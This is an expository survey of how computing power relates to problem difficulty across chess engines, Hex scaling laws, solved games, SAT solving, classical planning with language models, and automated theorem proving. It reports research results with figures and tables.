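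The choice of opening positions also affects the measured difference in strength. With a minute per game plus a little extra for each move, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that gave one side an advantage. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos (2020) had estimated that doubling Komodo's time would stop helping at a rating of 3700 to 3800, but he later withdrew such general estimates because the gain depends so much on openings and opponents. He also pointed out that a perfect player might not have the highest rating, because from a drawn position it could choose any move that keeps the draw, while an imperfect program might set traps and win more often against weak opponents.

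The gain from each doubling of search can also rise before it falls. Blass reports in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* that Stockfish gained 40 points when it went from 100 to 200 positions per move, and 286 when it went from 3,125 to 6,250. A program with very little compute plays badly even after a doubling, and one with a great deal is close to the point where its opponent stops making losing mistakes.

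The view that exponentially growing compute produces steady gains is therefore correct for the middle of the range. The regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso implies about 73 points per doubling, well below Fruit's gains and well above Stockfish 14's. Because a single program's gains eventually shrink, the nearly straight rise in chess ratings described in the Princeton post probably required successively better programs as well as faster machines.

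### How much time a better program is worth

Stockfish's developers also measure how much extra time an older version needs to play as well as a newer one. This avoids most of the trouble with Elo, because the two versions only have to score equally. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 in games with 10 seconds per player, and about 16 times as long in games with a minute. The newer version's advantage, measured in compute, therefore grew when both had more time.

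Computer Chess Index (2026) dates the two versions to July 2021 and September 2024. AI chips improve by 49% a year for the same money, which would compound to about 3.6-fold over that period. This supports the view that better algorithms matter more than added compute, at least for recent chess programs. But Stockfish's developers find improvements by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers, so the progress in algorithms took a lot of compute too.

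Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* found that Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, a program it describes as about as strong as a top human player. If that comparison is fair, better programs reduced the search needed to compete with the best human players by a factor of several hundred thousand.

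### Training compute and board size in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex to study how the compute needed for good play grows with the size of the problem. Unlike chess, which has one board size, Hex has the same rules on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game cannot end in a draw.

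Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. The network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these estimates to find better moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chooses and the results of the games. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and training them all took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time.

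Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games for each pair. The strongest also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set perfect play at zero Elo. For each board size, he took the best rating any network had reached with a given amount of training compute.

On every board, the best rating was flat at first, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Jones fitted the rising part with

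Elo = 510 · log₁₀(training compute) − 430 · (board width) − 4,400

A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 points. Each extra row and column on the board lowers a network's strength by 430 points, and making up that loss takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times more compute. With each step up in board size, a network also needs about 4 times more compute before it plays any better than at random.

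Jones notes that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, though the fitted slope gives about 70%. The result is similar in a simple model where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that model, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may work like collecting strategies, where the player with the larger collection is more likely to have the best one, but thinks the match may be a coincidence.

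The compute needed grows sevenfold with each step up in board size, which is exponential growth, as one would expect from complexity theory. But going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either colour, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of about 3¹⁷, or 129 million. That compute grows so much more slowly than the number of arrangements supports the view that complexity theory has little bearing on AI capability, because a network can learn to play well by examining only a tiny share of the positions.

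The compute needed for nearly perfect play grows exponentially with board size. Jones's fastest network took just under three hours on one graphics processor to reach that level on a 9×9 board. If the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 300 days and a 19×19 board almost 100,000 years. Jones's data stop at 9×9, so these estimates, especially the second, could be far off. Within the tested range, though, results from smaller boards predicted those from larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

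Jones also varied the size of the search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute let a network reach the same rating with about 15 times less search, until the search was down to a single position. For example, a network that examined 30 positions per move could match one that had a tenth of its training and examined 450. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to cover them all.

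The best balance between training and search depends on how much the system will play, because training happens once but every move needs a new search. If the exchange rate holds throughout, reaching a given strength takes the least total compute when training uses about 1.2 times as much as all the moves the system will ever make. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore train longer and search less per move. The exchange rate comes from small networks playing one game, and Jones did not claim that it applies elsewhere.

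*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros in which AlphaZero's rating in Connect Four and Pentago also rose with the logarithm of compute and of network size. They express the same result as a power law relating the odds of winning to each quantity. Their results also indicate how large a network to train for a given amount of compute.

### Solving a game

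Jones's best networks played about evenly with MoHex over 128 games, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that they play almost perfectly. Solving a game means proving which side wins, or that the game is a draw, when both sides play perfectly. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes two main standards. A weak solution lets a program always get at least the proven result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that could arise, including those that follow mistakes.

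| Game | Possible positions | Result with perfect play | Work reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | First player wins | Complete table in 47 hours on one processor core |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | About 10¹⁴ calculations over 18 years |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Draw | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Unknown | |
| Go | About 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Unknown | |

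James Allen and Victor Allis separately solved Connect Four in 1988, but a full table of results seemed infeasible. Böck (2025) produced one in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* by handling whole sets of positions at once. The method stores each set as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the board, so positions with common features share parts of the graph. The program first works out every position that can occur after each move, then works backwards from full boards, marking wins, draws and losses. The table takes 89.6 gigabytes, or about a sixth of a bit per position. Earlier researchers had estimated that a related method would take 93 days on a machine with more memory.

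Checkers and Othello have only weak solutions. Schaeffer (2007) began work on checkers in 1989 and finished in 2007. *Checker is solved* (2007) reports that dozens of computers ran almost continuously, and The Kurzweil Library's *Checkers ‘solved’ after years of number crunching* (2007) puts the total at 10¹⁴ calculations. Schaeffer's team worked backwards from positions with ten pieces or fewer and forwards from the start until the two searches met.

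For Othello, Takizawa had a strong program estimate the result of nearly 3 million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if the estimates were right. Checking those meant solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and all 2,587 estimates held up. At the search speed he reports, a single three-gigahertz processor core would need about 1,300 years. Alpha-beta pruning made this feasible, because proving that a side can at least draw requires checking every reply by its opponent but only one good move of its own each turn. Takizawa searched about one in every 7 billion possible positions.

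Solvers can also exploit a game's structure. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes how to identify the part of the board that a result depends on, so that a program can reuse the result wherever that part looks the same. A 7×7 Hex board has about 10²² positions, too many for plain search. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) reports that MoHex still solves most of them in under a minute on average, by detecting connections that the opponent cannot break and moves that cannot help.

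A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but chess has strong solutions only for positions with few pieces. Builders of endgame tables work backwards from every checkmate, recording the result of each position. Researchers in Moscow completed the tables for seven pieces in 2012, and others have since computed some endings with eight. In a widely used compressed format, the tables up to six pieces take about 150 gigabytes and those for seven take about 17 terabytes, so adding the seventh piece requires roughly a hundred times more storage.

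Perfect endgame knowledge adds little to a strong chess program's results. Tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces raised the ratings of Stockfish versions 6 to 11 by about 15 points, but raised Stockfish 15's by only 2.7. Stockfish 15 already plays those endings well enough that the tables rarely change the result of a game.

Takizawa speculates that chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, though perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs. The work reported for solving checkers and Othello was, in each case, within about a factor of three of the game's total number of positions raised to the power of two-thirds. If chess followed that pattern, solving it would require searching about 6 × 10²⁹ positions, or 400 billion times as many as Othello. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, a budget like Takizawa's would be enough after nearly 70 years. Two games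 are a weak basis for a forecast, and a better method could change the estimate completely.

The games that researchers solved in 2025 were much smaller. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports that a search on 20 processor cores solved all 15.8 million starting layouts of that two-player game in 92 minutes. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a reduced version of a one-player number puzzle, and still describes even counting the positions in chess and Go as difficult.

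Computational complexity does limit what AI can gain from compute when the goal is a guarantee of this kind. If the same two-thirds pattern holds, solving Go would mean searching about 10¹¹³ positions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. No increase in hardware could make that search possible, but programs have beaten the best human Go players without it since 2016.

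## Are real instances as hard as the worst case? Constraint solving and planning

A program that solves a game must handle every reply the opponent could make. Engineers and schedulers usually face one instance at a time, such as a chip design or this week's rota, and that instance may be much easier than the worst case of the same size. Researchers have studied this gap most closely in satisfiability (SAT).

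SAT is like 3-SAT, except that each condition, called a clause, can name any number of true-or-false variables instead of exactly three. A clause is still satisfied if at least one of its variables has the value the clause specifies for it. A solver must either find values for the variables that satisfy every clause or prove that none exist. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) point out in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that programmers can translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time, so one good solver can handle many kinds of problems.

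### Learning from conflicts

Suppose a factory must run machines B and C whenever it runs both A and E, but its power supply cannot support A, B and C together. A solver guesses that A is on, makes twenty guesses about other machines, and then guesses that E is on. The rules now force B and C on, which overloads the supply.

A simple search would undo its last guess and carry on. It could then meet the same overload again for each of the million or so combinations of the twenty other guesses. A modern solver traces the conflict back to the two guesses that caused it, those about A and E. It adds a clause, that A and E never run together, and jumps back to the guess about A. This clause rules out a quarter of all possible settings. Programmers call this method conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL.

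### Where random formulas are hardest

Researchers study typical difficulty by generating random 3-SAT formulas, choosing the three variables in each clause and their wanted values by chance. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. According to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), large formulas almost never have a solution once the ratio passes a critical value of about 4.26. Well below that value, they almost always have one. *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation* (2011) describes an easy-hard-easy pattern, in which solvers take longest near the critical value.

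With few clauses, most guesses can be part of some solution, so the solver rarely has to undo one. With many clauses, a few guesses are enough to cause a conflict, so the solver can reject large parts of the search early. Near the critical ratio, solutions are rare or absent, but a conflict may appear only after the solver has set many variables. The remaining solutions also split into exponentially many small clusters, so a program that changes a few variables at a time can easily get stuck between them.

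A simple count gives a rough estimate of the threshold. Each random clause rules out one in eight settings, so a formula with n variables and rn clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn) solutions on average. This falls below one when r is greater than 5.19. The true threshold is lower, at 4.26, because between these two values a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which raise the average, while nearly all the others have none.

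Near the threshold, the number of steps a solver needs grows exponentially. *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* reports that Walksat, a solver that repeatedly changes the values of variables in unsatisfied clauses, needed a number of steps proportional to 2^(0.1n) on the hardest formulas tested, where n is the number of variables. Ten more variables double the work, so a thousand times more compute adds only about a hundred variables. At this rate, the number of steps for a million variables would have about 30,000 digits.

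### Why industrial formulas are easier

Yet CDCL solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021). Many of these formulas come from checking hardware and software designs. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report that the ratio of clauses to variables is largely uncorrelated with how hard industrial formulas are.

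Nobody has fully explained why industrial formulas are easier than the worst case. One idea is that they may have small "backdoors", sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once the solver has set them. But industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and backdoor size is only weakly related to running time. Another idea is that their variables form communities, groups of variables that appear together in many clauses but share few with variables outside the group. *Hierarchical Community Structure* used nested communities to tell easy industrial formulas from hard random or artificial ones with very high accuracy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) argues that communities alone may not adequately explain the difference, and that probably no single explanation covers every industrial formula.

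Singh and colleagues propose an explanation for some formulas that come from arithmetic circuits. A solver may be able to work through such a formula in chunks, keeping only a short summary of what it has learned so far. They prove that a formula of this kind has a proof of size proportional to at most

n · 3^(w+s) · k · c

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks and c is the largest number of clauses in a summary. The number w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is how many clauses from the previous summary each new summary clause relies on. Only w and s appear in the exponent. If they grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and k and c grow no faster than n, the proof has polynomial size even for a very large formula.

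They show that this applies to formulas used to check that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order. The result guarantees fast solving only for an idealized solver that makes the right choices, and a poor division into chunks can produce exponentially large summaries. It is still useful because it identifies a structure that confines the exponential computation to a small part of the problem.

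A formula that is hard for one kind of solver may not be hard for another. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compares two families of unsolvable formulas with nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. At the largest size, a CDCL solver ran into 51 times as many conflicts on one family as on the other. Three language models from Meta and Mistral judged whether smaller formulas of both kinds had solutions. Two were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the family that was easier for the solver, but the third was 32 points less accurate on it.

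Verma also tested pigeonhole formulas, which state that every pigeon can have its own hole even though there is one more pigeon than holes. CDCL solvers provably need exponentially long proofs for these formulas. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses left the logical problem unchanged but cut one model's accuracy from 100% to 7%, so that model was apparently responding to the formula's appearance rather than working out whether it had a solution. None of the three models tested was a leading model in 2026, and they gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

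### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

Mathematicians had long wondered whether there was a way to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all had the same colour. Heule and colleagues translated the problem into SAT, with one variable for each number. They found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

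There are so many ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours that the count has 2,356 digits. Simplifying the formula left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. One program split the problem into a million parts by fixing some of the variables, then split each part again, and a CDCL solver solved the resulting pieces. This took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. With an earlier rule for choosing which variables to fix, it would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours, so tuning the rule by hand reduced the compute by a factor of more than eight.

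Solutions to problems in NP are always quick to check, but a proof that no solution exists can be enormous. A computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second, while the proof that 7,825 is impossible filled almost 200 terabytes and took about 16,000 processor hours to check. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a formally verified program, which took 2,608 processor days, almost twice the compute of the original search.

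The search also showed why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour. This explanation still depends on the search, because nobody has a short argument for why those four numbers must have those colours.

### Classical planning

In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, and every action has a predictable effect. For example, a plan for delivering a package from Paris to London might be to load it onto a truck, drive the truck to London and unload the package.

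If n yes-or-no facts describe the world, it has 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and more than a million for twenty.

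A program can decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether state A leads to state B within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every possible halfway state M, checking first whether A leads to M and then whether M leads to B, each within half as many steps. It can reuse the same memory for both checks. If a state consists of n facts, the checks nest about n levels deep and each level stores a few states, so the memory needed is roughly proportional to n², though the time may be enormous. Because n² is polynomial, planning is in PSPACE.

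Planning is also as hard as any problem in that class. Facts can represent the contents of a computer's memory and actions its steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends with the answer "yes". Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. His proof applies to planners that must accept any set of actions, but a single domain with fixed actions can be much easier.

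### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a domain with stacks of labelled blocks on a table. A planner must reach a given arrangement by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack to the table or onto another stack.

Finding some plan is easy. A block is misplaced if it, or any block beneath it, is on the wrong thing. The planner can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move each of them at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

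Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan for rearranging stacks of blocks is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from deadlocks. Suppose A is on X and B is on Y, and the goal is to have A on Y and B on X. Each block is in the other's way, so one has to go on the table first, and the plan takes three moves instead of two. In larger puzzles, deadlocks overlap, and moving one block to the table can break several of them. Choosing the fewest blocks that break every deadlock is much like choosing the fewest junctions where cameras could be placed to cover every street.

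### The 2025 dispute over reasoning models

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on larger and larger versions of four puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Towers of Hanoi. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their limits of up to 64,000 tokens.

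*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that the tests did not separate reasoning from writing out long answers and that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models wrote less because they recognized that they could not finish.

The objection about typing out the moves holds for tall towers. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which would not fit into 64,000 tokens even at three tokens per move. But the models' performance fell sharply beyond about eight discs, and nine discs take only 511 moves, so length limits cannot fully explain the drop. Later models could also write much longer plans.

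### Language models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks from eight domains, accepting any valid plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a plan of 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released in 2026, solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, GPT-5's total fell to 152 but Gemini's fell only to 231, so Gemini depended much less on familiar words.

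The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished in seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. The classical planners also remained decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans in Blocksworld. Their easiest puzzle in one series had 50 blocks in six stacks, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks covered the first and three covered the second. Moving each of these ten to the table takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Placing block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22. For their main puzzles in general, the shortest plan has

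2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions, where the goal blocks are those that make up the final stack. The series had 33 puzzles, with more stacks, taller stacks and more goal blocks each time. Gemini solved 16, always with the shortest plan. The classical planner LAMA, which accepts longer plans, solved the seven easiest, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none. When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, so its work grew in proportion to the length of the plan rather than exponentially.

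Bohnet and colleagues define a puzzle's volume as the number of stacks times their height times the number of goal blocks. They report that Gemini found the shortest plans up to a volume of about 40,000, after which failures became frequent. The limit seems lower in their detailed results, where the largest puzzle that Gemini solved had 52 stacks of up to 34 blocks and 12 goal blocks, for a volume of about 21,000. When they disguised the same puzzles as abstract graphs, Gemini solved only 14, but these included the largest of all, with a volume above 100,000 and a plan of 1,284 actions. A fixed limit on plan length therefore does not explain its failures on smaller puzzles.

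The comparison put the classical planners at a disadvantage by giving them only 60 seconds per puzzle. When Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, the planner LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 35 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The main puzzles were easier than the NP-hard case because Bohnet and colleagues never put two goal blocks in the same starting stack. This removed the overlapping deadlocks and let them calculate the shortest plan from a formula. In a harder series with two goal blocks per stack, Gemini found valid plans for 18 of 50 puzzles, but only five were the shortest possible. The others were typically about 30% longer. The results are good evidence that a language model can discover and carry out an efficient method, but they don't show it avoiding the exponential growth in compute that a hard problem requires.

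### Learning a strategy for each domain

In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a reusable set of rules for each domain instead of asking a language model for each plan. A checking program tested whether the rules always stopped and whether they solved the training tasks. A second copy of the model looked for tasks on which the rules would fail, and the first copy revised the rules. The finished rules then ran without the language model.

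The rules can mark a decision as one that may turn out wrong, and the program then tries the options one by one. If a task involves k such decisions with up to B options each, the program may have to try about Bᵏ combinations. The compute needed therefore grows exponentially only with the number of these decisions, not with the size of the task.

In nine of the ten domains in the first test set, the rules contained no uncertain decisions. The rules solved all 810 tasks in those domains, while the best classical planner solved 586. In the tenth domain, the crate-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the rules solved only 40 of 90 tasks. The table compares the rules with classical planners on the eight domains that the two studies share. The classical columns give the best result from the three planners in each study.

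| Domain | Classical, of 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, of 45 | Classical, of 90 | Learned rules, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 61 | 90 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 54 | 90 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 38 | 90 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 45 | 36 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 16 | 70 | 90 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 38 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
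| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 66 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 46 | 40 |

Learning the rules cost at most $2.37 in model fees for each of the nine domains, compared with $48.22 for Sokoban. These figures exclude the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Once learned, the rules solved most tasks within a second, while the classical planners were still solving additional tasks near the 30-minute limit.

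A second test set of 33 domains showed the same divide. In the 23 domains where the rules had no uncertain decisions, they solved 98% of the tasks, compared with 77% for Levitron, the best classical planner overall. In the other ten, the rules solved 61% and Levitron solved 79%.

The learned rules therefore did best in domains that have a fast method to find. In Blocksworld, for example, putting the blocks on the table and rebuilding takes at most two moves per block. Classical planners can struggle there because they start from a bare list of actions and have to search for a method that a person could explain in a sentence. Learning the method removed the need for that search. Drexler and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, rules without uncertain decisions cannot solve every solvable task in a domain where deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard.

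Within the hard domains, the complexity class did not predict the results well. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete in both Freecell, a card game, and Mprime, which involves deliveries with limited fuel. The learned rules solved 27 of 30 Mprime tasks, more than any classical planner. In Freecell they solved only 10 of 30, while each classical planner solved at least 28. The Mprime tasks may have had structure that the rules could use, but that explanation is circular unless someone can identify the structure without looking at the results.

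Sokoban is harder partly because some mistakes are permanent. A crate pushed into the wrong corner stays there, while every move in Blocksworld can be undone. Drexler and colleagues prove that no rules of their kind can solve every solvable Sokoban puzzle unless NP = PSPACE, because such rules produce only plans of polynomial length. The rules solved three of the 30 Sokoban puzzles in the second set, but the theorem does not explain these failures. The classical planners, which use ordinary search, solved between 22 and 27 of the same puzzles, so the failures reflect the learned rules as well as the domain.

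Language models also have trouble with deliberately simplified Sokoban puzzles. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models did consistently worse once a solution took more than 25 moves, and that giving them planning software helped only modestly. The paper suggests that the models have a fundamental limit on planning ahead. But Gemini produced a plan of 1,284 actions in the disguised Blocksworld puzzle, so the difficulty probably has more to do with Sokoban, or with how the models read its maps, than with the number of moves.

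## Can learning shrink the search in theorem proving?

Proving a theorem is a lot like planning. A prover starts with a goal and looks for a sequence of permitted steps that leaves nothing left to prove. The main difference is that mathematicians keep adding definitions and theorems to the available steps, and a good addition can turn a very long proof into a short one.

### States, steps and a checker

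Researchers usually run the search in a proof assistant such as Lean, which tracks the current state, meaning the facts a prover may use and the goals it still has to prove. Suppose the facts are that a and b are even, and the goal is to prove that a + b is even. Commands called tactics change the state. One tactic writes a as 2k, another writes b as 2m, a third gives k + m as half of a + b, and a fourth does the arithmetic that confirms this. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

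A prover with b plausible tactics at each of d steps has about bᵈ sequences to try, as in a game tree. Ten tactics and 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences. If a model narrows the tactics to two at each step, about a million sequences remain. A prover can also split the proof into lemmas, intermediate results that it proves separately. The table assumes that each sequence takes ten milliseconds to try.

| Options per step | One proof of 20 steps | Four lemmas of 5 steps each |
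|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ sequences, 32 billion years | 400,000 sequences, 67 minutes |
| 2 | 1.05 million sequences, 3 hours | 128 sequences, about a second |

Lemmas save so much because the costs of separate searches add up, while the options at successive steps multiply.

Both savings depend on good guesses. If the right tactic is among the model's two choices 95% of the time, the model keeps all 20 right tactics in only 36% of proofs. At 99%, it keeps them all in 82%. A prover also has to find suitable lemmas, and every wrong set wastes a search. Even so, with ten options per step, it could try about 250 trillion wrong sets of lemmas before using as much compute as the single long search.

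### Proofs that are long in one system and short in another

Good guesses cannot help when even the shortest proof is too long to write out, as with some statements in the arithmetic that Rabin and Fischer studied. In richer theories, no program can compute, from a provable statement's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could also decide whether any given statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

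Proof length also depends on the proof system. Kurt Gödel observed in the same year that moving to a stronger logic can shorten some proofs by an enormous factor. The pigeonhole principle, which makes satisfiability solvers so slow, is a simpler example. A proof system called resolution has only one rule, which combines two conditions into a third. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it derives "B or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes.

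Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976, by letting the prover define new variables. His proof assumes that 11 pigeons each have their own hole among ten. It removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was using that hole, it moves that pigeon to the hole the removed pigeon left, so ten pigeons now fit into nine holes. After nine such rounds, two pigeons each have their own hole although only one hole is left, which is impossible. The new variables record which pigeon is where after each round, and the proof's length grows only as a fixed power of the number of holes. A faster computer could not have found such a short proof using resolution alone, because none exists.

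The difficulty is knowing which definition to add. Aenugu (2026) suggests in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that a new concept is worth seeking if finding it and then solving the problem with it is expected to take less work than carrying on without it. A prover can't know in advance how much work either option will take, but working for a long time with little progress is a sign that it should change its approach.

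Aenugu also calculates that if a million ideas are arranged in groups of ten, nested six levels deep, someone can find the right one by considering about 60 options. This assumes the searcher can pick the right group at every level, which is often the hard part. Aenugu uses episodes from the history of mathematics to support an argument about how to divide effort, but proves nothing about the length of proofs.

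### Provers and the compute they use

PutnamBench is a set of 660 problems written in Lean and taken from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) of the Chinese company ByteDance compared their prover with four earlier ones.

| Prover | Work per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 18 H20-days | 50.4% |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% |
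| Hilbert | 1,840 attempts on average | 70.0% |
| Aleph Prover | 1,834 tool calls on average | 75.8% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 H20-days | 87.9% |

An H20-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the H100's speed at this kind of arithmetic. Ten H20-days are at most 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. AlphaProof used 50 times as many chip-days, but the ratio in operations could be quite different because it ran on TPUs, Google's own chips, whose generations differ several-fold in speed. The figures also exclude the compute used to train each system.

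The two Seed-Provers can be compared more directly because they ran on the same kind of chip. The new version solved 249 more problems with a little over half the compute per problem. Its central model alone, using much less compute than the old system's 18 chip-days, solved 359 problems to the old system's 331, so training had replaced a large amount of search.

The full system solved 580 by splitting problems into lemmas. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a second turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas. The central model then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system splits that lemma again. The researchers trained the outlining model to produce at least three lemmas and rejected any outline that contained a false one. The full system also used more compute than the central model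 alone, so the gain from 359 to 580 does not isolate the value of lemmas.

Chen and colleagues found that the number of problems solved rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Most solutions came within the first few hours, but a few came as late as the 53rd hour, as expected if returns are logarithmic. The result covers only one system on one set of problems.

### How much more search adds

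If the model stays fixed, the gains from more search can run out quickly. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested Reaper-1, a small language model that proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain in a proof. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's uses these estimates, exploring a state on each pass through the tree, called a simulation. The search needs only one tactic to succeed for each goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into several, it must prove them all. Reaper-1 made 32 attempts at each of 244 competition-style problems from the miniF2F test.

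| Simulations per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 512 | 188 |
| 1,024 | 191 |
| 2,048 | 194 |
| 4,096 | 194 |
| 8,192 | 195 |

Doubling the search from 2,048 to 4,096 simulations led to no new proofs, and doubling it again added one theorem. One reason is that, over 32 attempts, even the smallest budget allows more than 16,000 simulations per problem. The 49 unsolved problems are also probably much harder than the rest. On PutnamBench, Reaper-1 solved only 21 of 660 problems.

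Better guidance helped far more than sixteen times as much search. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on proofs that its own searches had found. This took 60 days of work on an Nvidia A100 chip and raised the number of problems solved from 152 to 195. The prover also depends on a separate program that selects relevant theorems from Lean's library. When the researchers replaced this selector with MePo, an older program that follows fixed rules, the same model with the same search solved 30 fewer problems.

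On the problems that the model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, training also cut the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2 and the average search tree from about 2,368 states (the paper prints 2.368, which must be a misprint) to 119. If a tree has about bᵈ states, where d is the proof length, the effective branching factor b rose from roughly 1.4 to 2.5, so the search shrank because it became shallower, even though it branched more.

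The smaller tree overstates that saving, because the steps got bigger. The typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and the time Lean took to run it rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Multiplying states by time per tactic gives about 28 seconds before training and 5 seconds after, so the saving is about five-fold, not the twenty-fold that the tree alone suggests. In the last stage of training, the tree shrank by a quarter but the time per tactic nearly tripled, so by the same rough calculation Lean's running time doubled. Wang and colleagues had trained the model to minimize the number of steps, and it learned to put more computation into each one.

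### From exam questions to open problems

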